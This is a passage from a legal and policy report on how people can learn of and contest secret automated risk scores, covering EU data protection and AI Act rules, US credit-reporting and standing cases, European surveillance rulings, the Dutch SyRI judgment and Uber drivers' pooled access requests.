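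German tax law, for example, limits what tax offices must tell taxpayers, and it forbids publishing details of the offices' risk management systems if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Taxpayers can learn from the statute that such systems exist, but not what raises a score.

Because Article 23 requires legislation, a government cannot properly restrict these rights through an internal memo, as the Romanian authorities in effect tried to do. But a public statute can still disclose very little. A clause that lets a ministry "process data to detect irregular claims" would reveal the scoring only to readers who already suspected it. This is Pozen's problem of specification again, in which a more general description can hide a deeper secret. Police and intelligence agencies work under separate rules with wider exceptions, which matter most when someone tries to go to court.

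### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, imposes a more direct duty. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including deciding on public benefits, rating creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assessing the security risk of people who enter the EU. An organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to it, even if they don't ask. In the worked example, all 10,000,000 people would be due a notice, including the 9,892,100 whom the system never flagged.

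The law does not cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, so ATS, with its hand-written rules, might not have counted as AI. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The benefits category covers systems used to assess eligibility or to help grant, reduce or reclaim payments, and an authority could argue that a model which only chooses whom to investigate does neither. Police uses follow the separate rules for police data.

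Article 86 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person must request the explanation, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. Górski argues that for credit scores, the right comes instead from the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. Under that directive, borrowers can ask for an understandable explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and risks.

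The duty to inform was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The postponement does not name the chapter that contains the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed, so it probably has little practical effect until then. Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their operators significantly change the design. But public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, and the EU's own large migration and border databases must comply by the end of that year. Many of the scores now used in Europe can therefore continue for years before this duty applies to them.

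### The Digital Omnibus and the right to ask

The other part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, including three of the provisions that affect the claimant's case. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the EU has not yet adopted it.

The first change concerns the duty to give notice when collecting data directly from a person. The Commission proposes to exempt small-scale, low-risk dealings, and it has a good case. A roofer who writes down a customer's address currently has to supply the same kind of notice as a large company, although the customer plainly knows who the roofer is and why he needs it. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), one of the June drafts from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, would extend the exemption to sports clubs that manage their members'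 details. It would not exempt employers or dealings with public authorities, so the welfare claimant would still get her notice.

The change to access requests is more contentious. The Commission wants operators to be able to refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It is responding to real abuses, such as people sending a request and then offering to drop it for money. But its explanatory text would also treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive. That would most affect people who don't know that a score exists, because they can only ask for everything the operator has on them.

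The June draft appears to drop the passage on broad requests. It would let an operator refuse a request if the operator can demonstrate an abusive intention, and repeated requests would not automatically count as abusive. But it keeps some worrying examples of abuse, including requests meant to harm a court case or to burden public authorities. An agency in a dispute with a claimant might well suspect the claimant of either.

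The proposal would also change Article 22. At present, if a person could make a decision just as well, that can count against an operator's claim that it needs to automate the decision for a contract. The Commission would remove this obstacle and reword the article as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argued in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that the package goes well beyond streamlining procedures. By the time of EDRi's next analysis, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council seemed to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The June draft restores the wording that gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but it keeps the looser test for contracts.

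### How strong the case for simplification is

The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. According to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission says the package should make EU rules easier to apply and the economy more competitive without lowering the protection of fundamental rights. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon, a critic of the package, calls the instinct behind simplification sound and praises the Commission's plan for fewer cookie banners. But Berjon objects to parts of the package, including the narrower right of access, arguing that it would create new uncertainty that only large companies can afford. Berjon adds that, by the Commission's evaluation, all of its simplification packages together would save less than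 €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07% of the EU's GDP.

*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for a committee of the European Parliament, usefully separates the proposal's administrative simplifications from its changes of substance. Sparing the roofer a form is simplification, because the form would only tell the customer what she already knows. Allowing an operator to refuse a request because of the requester's purpose is a change of substance, because it affects who can find out about a score.

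The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mainly covers other matters, reporting that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data, eased the use of data for training AI and revised the rules on cookies. Campaigners think the result is still too generous to companies. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies could lawfully process almost any personal data "in the context of AI". That would affect whether a company may score people more than whether it must tell them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), by contrast, complained on 11 June that the Council's draft then moved much of the real reform into recitals and regulators' guidance.

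The Parliament still has to settle its position before the two institutions can negotiate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027, though EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026.

### Testing the changes on past cases

The Commission did not publish a full impact assessment with the proposal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes an attempt to fill part of this gap by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They examined how four cases in which workers or regulators had successfully challenged abuses of workplace data might have gone under the proposal.

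Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used access requests to learn how the platforms' systems managed them, and a Dutch appeal court largely backed them in 2023. The researchers think the companies would now have more grounds to resist, since they could argue that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers might have to write more specific requests, challenge refusals or hire lawyers to get information the companies already held. In a related case, Uber closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The researchers think Uber could now more easily argue that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers.

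This forecast comes from researchers at a trade union institute and applies the Commission's version of the proposal, which the Council has since altered. It is more convincing on access requests than on closed accounts. The Dutch court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in three of four closures, and the proposal would not change that finding. Even if Uber could show under the proposal that it needed to automate, it would still have to offer drivers human review and a chance to respond, which it had not done.

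The drivers knew that software was managing them, but a claimant who doesn't suspect she is being scored won't send an access request, so narrowing the right of access doesn't affect her directly. It may still harm her, because a request from someone more suspicious can uncover a system that others have never heard of. One remedy would be to let non-profit bodies bring complaints that no individual has asked them to bring. Article 80 of the GDPR allows member states to do this but doesn't require it. FES's *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, a report from a German political foundation, finds that data rights at work are widely underenforced and recommends making Article 80 mandatory in full.

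### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets organisations make significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Its main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human review and contest the result. Someone refused by an automated decision should therefore be told that it was automated. The Act also confirms that an organisation answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search.

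Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 also has an exemption for "risk assessment systems" that central or local government uses to collect tax or to detect fraud against public funds. An authority need not tell a person how such a system has classified her, in a notice or in reply to an access request, to the extent that telling her would prevent the system from working effectively. The Department for Work and Pensions could try to rely on this for the model that picks Universal Credit claims to check for fraud. The exemption covers the individual's classification, so it gives the department no obvious grounds for hiding the model's existence.

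### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs reports that one company compiles about people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance, housing or jobs. If a business refuses someone or gives her worse terms because of such a report, it must give her an adverse action notice. The notice must name the company that supplied the report and explain that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute mistakes. If a credit score contributed to the decision, the notice must also include the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

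Employers have to act earlier. Before obtaining a report on an applicant, they must tell her in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of it, they must give her a copy so that she can correct an error while she can still get the job.

These notices reach people who would never have thought to ask, just after the score has affected them, but nearly everyone else gets no notice. In the worked example, an authority under a similar rule would notify the 12,995 people whose wrongdoing its investigators confirmed, or 0.13% of those it scored. It would not notify the 94,905 people it flagged, checked and cleared, although investigators will have visited some of them at home.

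Even a person with a bad score isn't always owed a notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the insurer GEICO had not offered a driver its best rate, but it would have offered the same rate if it had ignored credit history. The Supreme Court held that GEICO had therefore not taken an adverse action and owed no notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also excludes judgements a company makes from its own dealings with a customer, so a shop that rates customers only on their purchases from it does not owe them a notice under the Act.

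### Hidden scores for job applicants

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to extend these duties to hiring software. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold AI, whose software large employers use to sort applications. According to their complaint, Eightfold gathers information about applicants beyond what they submit and rates each one's fit for the job from zero to five, but applicants never see the rating. The complaint also alleges that employers may discard low-rated applications before a person reads them.

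The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's term for a company that assembles or evaluates information about people for others to use. If so, job applicants should have heard about the report beforehand, given their permission, and received a copy before any rejection. The plaintiffs don't need to show that the ratings were wrong or biased.

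Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media and says that it uses data that applicants or its customers provide. The source of the data is central to the case because a spreadsheet that an employer uses to rank its own applicants is not a consumer reporting agency, and Eightfold can argue that its product is a more capable version of the same tool. That argument is weaker if the company combines an employer's applications with data it has collected elsewhere, as the complaint alleges. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view to the plaintiffs' in its October 2024 guidance on algorithmic scores for workers, but withdrew the guidance in May 2025.

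If the plaintiffs win, American job applicants could learn of such scores before any rejection, earlier than most borrowers do. A ruling for them would not apply to an employer that builds its own scoring model and uses only its own data.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires a federal agency that keeps records on people and looks them up by name or number to publish a notice describing the system in the Federal Register. Citizens and permanent residents can normally ask to see their records and have them corrected. Agencies can exempt many law enforcement, intelligence and investigative records from these rights, and the Department of Homeland Security used such exemptions for its Automated Targeting System (ATS).

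The Act also has a rule for some benefit programmes that match their records by computer. An agency generally cannot cut someone's payments because of a match until it has independently checked the information, told her what it found and given her time to respond. A rule like that would have made Robodebt work very differently.

An agency must publish that a system exists and what kinds of people and records it covers, whatever exemptions it claims. An official who wilfully runs a system without the required notice commits a misdemeanour and faces a fine of up to $5,000. On paper, US law therefore forbids federal agencies from hiding the existence of their files on Americans. Yet the Department of Homeland Security rated travellers for years under a notice published for another database.

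## Can a score be contested in court by someone who was never told of it?

OQ's case against the credit bureau SCHUFA began with a refused loan. A traveller whom US border officials were rating in 2003 had no such refusal to alert her, and even if she had learned of the rating, a court might not have heard her case. Courts normally decide disputes between particular people, so they require a claimant to show that the defendant has harmed her or soon will. An operator that keeps its scoring secret also withholds most of the evidence she would need. American federal courts apply the harm requirement strictly, while European courts have relaxed it in several ways.

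Most of the cases concern phone tapping, internet surveillance and terrorist watchlists, and mainly show how judges treat people who cannot prove what a government has done to them. Only a few, on Dutch welfare, French phone records and European air travel, deal with automated screening of a population.

### Proof of harm in American courts

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs standing, which means she must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court could put right. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights researchers challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad once a special secret court had approved its general procedures. The claimants regularly spoke to people likely to interest the government.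 One of them, the lawyer Scott McKay, had a client whose calls and emails the government had intercepted about 30,000 times under an earlier law.

By five votes to four, the Court held that they had no standing. The harm they feared had to be "certainly impending", and it would happen only if:

- the government targeted their foreign contacts;
- it used the 2008 law and not one of its other powers;
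- the secret court approved;
- the interception succeeded;
- the claimants were taking part in the conversations.

The claimants could only guess whom the government was targeting. Even if they had proved an interception, they would also have had to prove which legal power the government had used. Some claimants had begun travelling abroad to talk to people in person, but the Court said they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought it very likely that the government would intercept some of their conversations, since it had the motive, the ability and a record of doing so.

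The claimants also argued that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. *Access to Justice*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, calls this a Catch-22 because the law's secrecy made it impossible to prove that the government was targeting the claimants. The Supreme Court replied that this was no reason to find standing, and that others could still raise the issue. Phone and internet companies could object to the government's orders, and the government had to warn anyone against whom it planned to use the intercepted material in legal proceedings. The Justice Department did not give defendants that warning until October 2013, eight months after the ruling and after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had made the surveillance public.

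The Court also rejected a compromise in which the government would tell the judge in private whether it had intercepted the claimants' communications. The Court objected that a terrorist could file a lawsuit to find out whether he was under surveillance, because the judge's decision to hear or dismiss the case would tell him. emptywheel's blog post on the ruling, *Courts Won't Be Reviewing Legality of Counterterrorism Programs Anytime Soon*, quotes the footnote that makes this objection.

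Eight years later, the Court considered a secret label that had definitely existed. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked consumers' files with an alert that their name was a "potential match" for one on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had compared names alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*. Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held, again by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false label. It compared the alerts on the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

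TransUnion may well have sent out some of the other 6,332 people's reports too. Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* notes that the Court acknowledged this but held that the claimants had not proved it. The claimants also had not shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts, so the Court saw no evidence that the risk of disclosure had distressed them. The Court therefore treated a person's ignorance of a label as a reason to think it had not harmed her.

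It is easier to prove that a population-wide system scored you than it was to prove surveillance in *Clapper*. Once the Automated Targeting System (ATS) was public, any air passenger could show with a boarding pass that it had rated her, because it rated nearly everybody. *TransUnion* is the greater obstacle. In the worked example, the system did not flag 9,892,100 of the people it scored, and their scores sit in a file, much like the unsent letter in a drawer that the Court said harms no one. The 99,900 people it wrongly flagged have a better claim if officers searched them, but they would have to show that the score, rather than chance or an officer's hunch, led to the search.

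A woman whom officers had searched on six trips in a row might be able to contest her score in court. She could also ask for an order to stop the practice, since the Supreme Court left room for such orders when the harm is imminent and substantial. Some claims against companies could go to state courts, which make their own rules about who may sue.

### Complaints without proof in Strasbourg

In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers, including a judge and a prosecutor, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a law that let the authorities open people's post and tap their phones without always telling them afterwards. The lawyers had no evidence that anyone had tapped their phones, and the government assured the Court that nobody had. The Court heard the case anyway, because otherwise a state could remove a person's right simply by keeping her unaware of the violation.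 Since then, people have in some circumstances been able to challenge a secret surveillance law there without showing that it was used on them.

The lawyers lost on the merits. The Court agreed that someone who never hears of the surveillance has little chance of challenging it in court, but it accepted that telling them could ruin a long investigation. German law required the authorities to notify people once doing so would do no harm, and a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised the surveillance in the meantime.

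The United Kingdom had no such duty to notify. Instead, anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can see the secret files. Malcolm Kennedy, who believed that the authorities were interfering with his calls, received its standard answer that it had made no determination in his favour, which meant that either nobody had intercepted his communications or the interception was lawful. In *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010), the Strasbourg court found this arrangement adequate. The standard answer also avoids the problem that worried the U.S. Supreme Court in *Clapper*, because a terrorist can't learn from it whether he is under surveillance, though an innocent person can't either.

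*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) set out when a person can challenge secret surveillance without proving that it was used on them. Roman Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, objected to a system that gave the Russian security service direct access to mobile phone networks. Russian courts had rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European Court of Human Rights first requires that the law could affect the claimant, either because they belong to a group it targets or because it covers every user of a service. If their country offers no effective remedy, they don't have to show anything more. If it does, they must also show that something about their own situation puts them at risk. A remedy can be effective if the state notifies people afterwards, or if anyone who suspects surveillance can complain without having been notified.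 Zakharov won because Russia offered neither.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects communications on a huge scale and searches them for items such as particular email addresses. This resembles population scoring because the agency starts with a great many people and selects a few for analysts to examine. The Court thought a remedy that doesn't depend on notification might protect people better than one that does, because a government can usually cite national security to avoid notifying anyone. Britain still lost, partly because no independent body approved the interception warrants in advance.

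In its first decade or so, the British tribunal upheld only a handful of more than a thousand complaints. That is weak evidence of how the agencies behaved, because most complainants had probably never been under surveillance. In 2015 the tribunal told Amnesty International's London organisation that the eavesdropping agency GCHQ had kept its emails for longer than GCHQ's own rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had lost *Clapper* two years earlier for lack of proof. The tribunal at first named an Egyptian organisation instead of Amnesty and corrected itself nine days later. Nobody outside the closed proceedings could have noticed the mistake.

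The Strasbourg judges examined who authorises a search, who supervises it and who hears complaints, but not how many of the people British analysts looked at had done anything wrong. Under their approach, a claimant need not prove that the state watched her, but she still has to know that the system exists. The German lawyers had read a published law, and the British campaigners were acting on Snowden's disclosures. People know much less about newer methods. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that British intelligence agencies probably use AI to track people and identify targets, almost entirely in secret.

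### Notice and air passengers in Luxembourg

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on the automated screening of whole populations. Campaign groups brought both cases in national courts, so no phone user or traveller had to prove anything about themselves. In the first case, La Quadrature du Net challenged a French law that required phone and internet companies to use software to search their customers' connection data for signs of terrorism.

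In 2020, the Court allowed such analysis only while a country faces a serious and genuine threat to its national security, and only if a court or independent body can review the decision to use it. It required the authorities to publish general information about the analysis, but not to notify everyone individually. If a person's data match the criteria and the authorities identify her to investigate further, they must tell her individually as soon as doing so no longer endangers their work.

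Under that rule, the authority in the worked example would make one announcement to 10,000,000 people and eventually send notices to the 107,900 it flagged. Unlike American adverse action notices, these would also reach the people whom investigators cleared. The announcement would keep the system from being a deep secret. The rule's weakness is that an agency can keep saying it is too early to notify anyone.

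The second case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerned the EU law on screening air passengers' booking data. According to European Commission figures, staff found that at least five out of six people picked out by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, and the rest were only suspects. The Court upheld the law but interpreted it narrowly, relying on staff to check every match. It also required the screening criteria to take account of facts both for and against a passenger. An authority would probably need to talk to passengers to learn those facts.

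The law refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that change their own criteria or weights without human review. It reasoned partly that if staff could not tell why a program had flagged a passenger, she might lose any real chance of challenging the flag in court. It is less clear whether the ruling excludes a model that learns its weights from past cases and then stays fixed, as Rotterdam's did.

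A passenger who wants to challenge a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, though officials may at first withhold the criteria themselves. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program, and so must she unless state security is at risk. This goes further than the Strasbourg cases, because the judge would see the scoring rule itself. But the judge would be deciding only one passenger's case, and might never learn how often the rule was wrong about others.

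### SyRI

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") is the clearest case of a court stopping the scoring of a population. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces it to a 2003 agreement between public bodies to exchange data. An early project used water consumption figures to check the living situation of benefit recipients in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2013 without a debate, and the government largely ignored warnings from two advisory bodies that the rules hardly limited the data it could collect.

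The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for them. If the minister agreed, the government announced the project in its official gazette.
2. The bodies sent their files to a foundation called the Information Bureau. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education and benefits.
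3. The Bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files and ran the risk model. The model gave points for each risk indicator it found, and anyone who reached the threshold became a potential hit.
4. The Bureau restored the names of the potential hits and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent a risk report on each of those people to the bodies that had asked for the project, and kept a record of it for up to two years. Police and prosecutors could request the reports.
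6. The bodies told the minister what their investigations had found, so that the ministry could adjust the model.

The State told the court that rarer indicators usually earned more points. Rarity alone is a poor sign of fraud, because people can have unusual circumstances for innocent reasons. One of the government's few published examples was a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time, which could describe an honest market trader.

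The State refused to disclose the model and its indicators, even to the judges, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. It had already refused to tell Parliament, in case the information leaked. It said that SyRI only used a simple decision tree to compare existing records, but the judges could not check this. They accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, because ministers had told Parliament so, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

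Dutch law lets an organisation sue to protect the interests it was set up to promote. The court admitted four organisations as claimants, including Privacy First, which acts for all Dutch citizens. It turned away the National Client Council, whose members represent benefit recipients, because the council had no legal personality. It also rejected two individual claimants, the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, because they had shown no concrete connection between their lives and SyRI's data. The possibility that SyRI would one day process their records was not enough. The writers therefore had much the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, and the case went ahead only because the organisations did not need to prove that SyRI had scored anyone in particular. Someone living in one of the Rotterdam districts named in the gazette might have had a better claim than the writers.

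SyRI's legislation did not require anyone to tell people that the system had processed their data or produced a risk report about them. People could ask whether the register held a report on them, but they would first have had to suspect that there was one. The Dutch court saw this as a problem even for people SyRI had not flagged, since they could not know whether the State had handled their data properly. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, thought that a label in a person's file did not harm them if it was never used.

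The court accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion, and it did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But it held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention, for several connected reasons:

- Nobody outside could verify the indicators, the model or the final selection by the analysts.
- The State had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and nobody could check whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants.
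- Each body judged only whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand.

The claimants in *Clapper* lost because they could not prove what the government was doing, whereas the Dutch State lost largely because it would not show the court how it was acting. The Dutch claimants had relied mainly on Strasbourg surveillance cases, but the judges thought interception was too different from risk scoring for those cases to guide them directly. They drew instead on a 2008 Strasbourg judgment about police storage of DNA and fingerprints.

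The ruling against SyRI was narrow. The court refused to order the State to release the models or destroy the data it had collected, and it left public bodies' general power to exchange data in force. It did not decide whether SyRI had broken particular articles of the GDPR, and it said that risk profiles could be lawful. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the government could win a case about a similar system by being more open about it. They also say SyRI seems never to have uncovered much fraud, which may explain why the government gave it up without appealing. According to Privacy First, the lawsuit had already led several municipalities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019. Rotterdam continued to score people until 2021 with its own fraud model, which the case did not cover.

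The judges could find a risk of discrimination but not discrimination itself, because they had no figures. An individual would rarely have them either. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank's website rejecting a customer's loan application. To prove indirect discrimination, she has to show that the system disadvantages a protected group, such as women, but she can see only her own refusal. Even a scored person who gets a notice and a hearing may need someone else to obtain the records of thousands of other people.

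### Letting someone else read the file

Some countries deal with secret files by letting an official or a vetted lawyer read them for the person concerned.

| Remedy | Who reads the file | What the person may learn | What the reader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect access (EU police data) | A data protection authority | At least that the authority has done its checks | Whether the police hold the data lawfully and accurately |
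| Security-cleared advocate (UK) | A judge and a vetted lawyer | The outline of the case against her | The evidence for one decision, which could include a score |
| Watchlist redress (US) | Officials at the agencies involved | Usually only that the review is over | Whether she is on the list and should be |

The EU's 2016 directive on police data gives people indirect access to their files. If the police refuse to show a person her data, she can ask the data protection authority to examine it for her. In Belgium, a man was refused a security clearance for a job because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data to check his records, and it told him little more than that it had checked them. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that he could challenge even this answer before a judge, who must be able to see the reasons and evidence behind it.

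These checks can find many errors. France has had indirect access since 1978, long before the directive. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, reported that only 17% of the police records on suspects it checked at people's request in 2008 were accurate. It had 66% corrected, some in minor ways, and 17% deleted. People who ask for a check are probably more likely than others to have a faulty record, so these figures do not give the error rate of the whole database.

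Indirect access is unusual because a person can use it without naming a system. She can ask the authority to check whatever the police hold on her, and it may find a score she has never heard of, though it may not be allowed to tell her. The authority normally checks the data, not the scoring rule. If it receives thousands of requests, it could also evaluate the score by looking for patterns across the files.

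The UK introduced security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in 1997 for deportation cases that involved secret evidence, and has since extended their use to other civil cases. A special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the person in closed hearings, but normally may not discuss the material with her after seeing it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that a detained person must know enough about the allegations to give her advocate useful instructions. If she learns that the government says she was at a certain address on a certain day, she can say where she was, but if she learns nothing, the advocate can only look for weaknesses in the government's papers.

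A special advocate with a statistician's help could question a risk score quite effectively, by asking for its error rates or running altered copies of the person's record through the model, as reporters did in Rotterdam. But the advocate is appointed only after a case has started, so the person must already have suffered something she could contest.

In the United States, travellers who have repeated trouble at airports or borders can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme. The department has said that about 98% of applicants have no connection to the terrorist watchlist, though a rule in ATS may still have picked out some of them. For years the programme's letters did not say whether the applicant was on any list. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this was unconstitutional for people on the No Fly List. The government then told seven of the 13 claimants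 that they were not on it. Americans whom an airline has refused to board can now learn whether they are on the list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. An appeals court found the new procedure adequate in 2019.

Courts have only occasionally established what went wrong in a secret file. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the No Fly List. She sued in 2006, and the government resisted for years on grounds of secrecy. After a trial, a judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had misread the instructions on a form and ticked the wrong boxes. The court could correct that mistake because it concerned one person and had a single cause. A risk score might have flagged Ibrahim even if every entry in her file was accurate, and the judge would then have needed to know how often the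 score was wrong about people like her.

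## What have people learned once a scoring system came to light?

Rahinah Ibrahim had reason to suspect she was on a secret list because police handcuffed her at an airport. Most people who are scored get no hint like that. Many learned of the system years later from a reporter, a lawyer or the authority itself, and what they could then judge depended on which records were left.

Most of the evidence comes from the Netherlands and Britain. It includes two systems that did not calculate risk scores: the Dutch tax authority's FSV, a list of suspicions that officials typed in, and Uber's algorithm, which sets drivers' pay. Both still show what people can learn from seeing their records.

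### How systems surface

| Route | What somebody must suspect first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | That this kind of authority may be scoring people | Rotterdam, the UK's benefit models |
| Access request | That this organisation holds a file on the requester | Uber, SCHUFA |
| Lawsuit | That a system caused a particular loss | Michigan's MiDAS, Workday |
| Pooled cases | That other people have had the same trouble | Idaho's care budgets, Dutch student grants |
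| Leak or slip | Nothing, but an insider must act or blunder | Snowden's documents, Rotterdam's training data |
| Official notice or letter | Nothing, but the authority must write | The Automated Targeting System (ATS), the Dutch FSV list |

A person who suspects nothing has to wait for a leak or a letter, or for somebody more suspicious.

People who suspect that a scoring system is in use can still be unable to get its details. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* reports that when EPIC, the US privacy group, asked government agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial tool for detecting benefit fraud, many never replied. Some sent contracts that promised tests of how well the tool worked, but resisted releasing the results, partly by calling them proprietary. In Michigan, most of what lawyers know about MiDAS came out through lawsuits. Ten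 years after its launch, a lawyer for the people it accused still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

Anyone who sues over scoring software has to connect their loss to it. Job applicants rarely can, because a rejection looks the same whether a person or software made it. In 2023 applicants sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen candidates. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that most of the newer claims could go ahead, including one that the software treats career gaps as a sign of disability. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions. Experts told the reporter that such suits may be rare because many applicants don't know when employers use AI.

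Some job applicants may learn through the Workday case itself that software screened them. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action. Rejected applicants aged 40 or over must choose to join, so they first have to hear about the case. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. For many of these applicants, a notice about the case would be the first sign of the screening, but it wouldn't show how the software had rated them.

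### Drivers who pooled their files

Uber's drivers in Britain knew that software set their pay, but not how much of each fare the company kept. Uber used to take a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers' weekly statements stopped showing the fares, and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

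When drivers make access requests, Uber must send them their data, and the files included fares. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests on drivers' behalf. They combined the files of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files with no number linking payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

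Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, and one of their choices considerably changed the pay figures. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on the way to a passenger or carrying one. An employment tribunal had also counted the time spent waiting for a job, and when drivers at the session saw a graph, they called the line that included this time "the real line".

| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
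|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber was right that its average share of the fare was still 25%, but its median share had risen to 29%. It took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, sometimes more than half, and lost money on some others. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, Uber kept £11.70 after paying the driver, up 38% from £8.47.

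The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed too. The 258 volunteers came from about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people with grievances may have been more likely to sign up. A year of fares was also unusable because Uber had changed what one column in its files meant. Even so, drivers had suspected for months that Uber was taking more than 25%, and the study gave them a way to check.

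Pooling works less well for a risk score. Each driver supplied data on nearly 6,000 trips, whereas a claimant who asks for her file may get a single score. In the worked example, 258 people chosen at random would include about three whom the system had flagged. Campaigners would need about 9,300 requests to find 100 flagged people.

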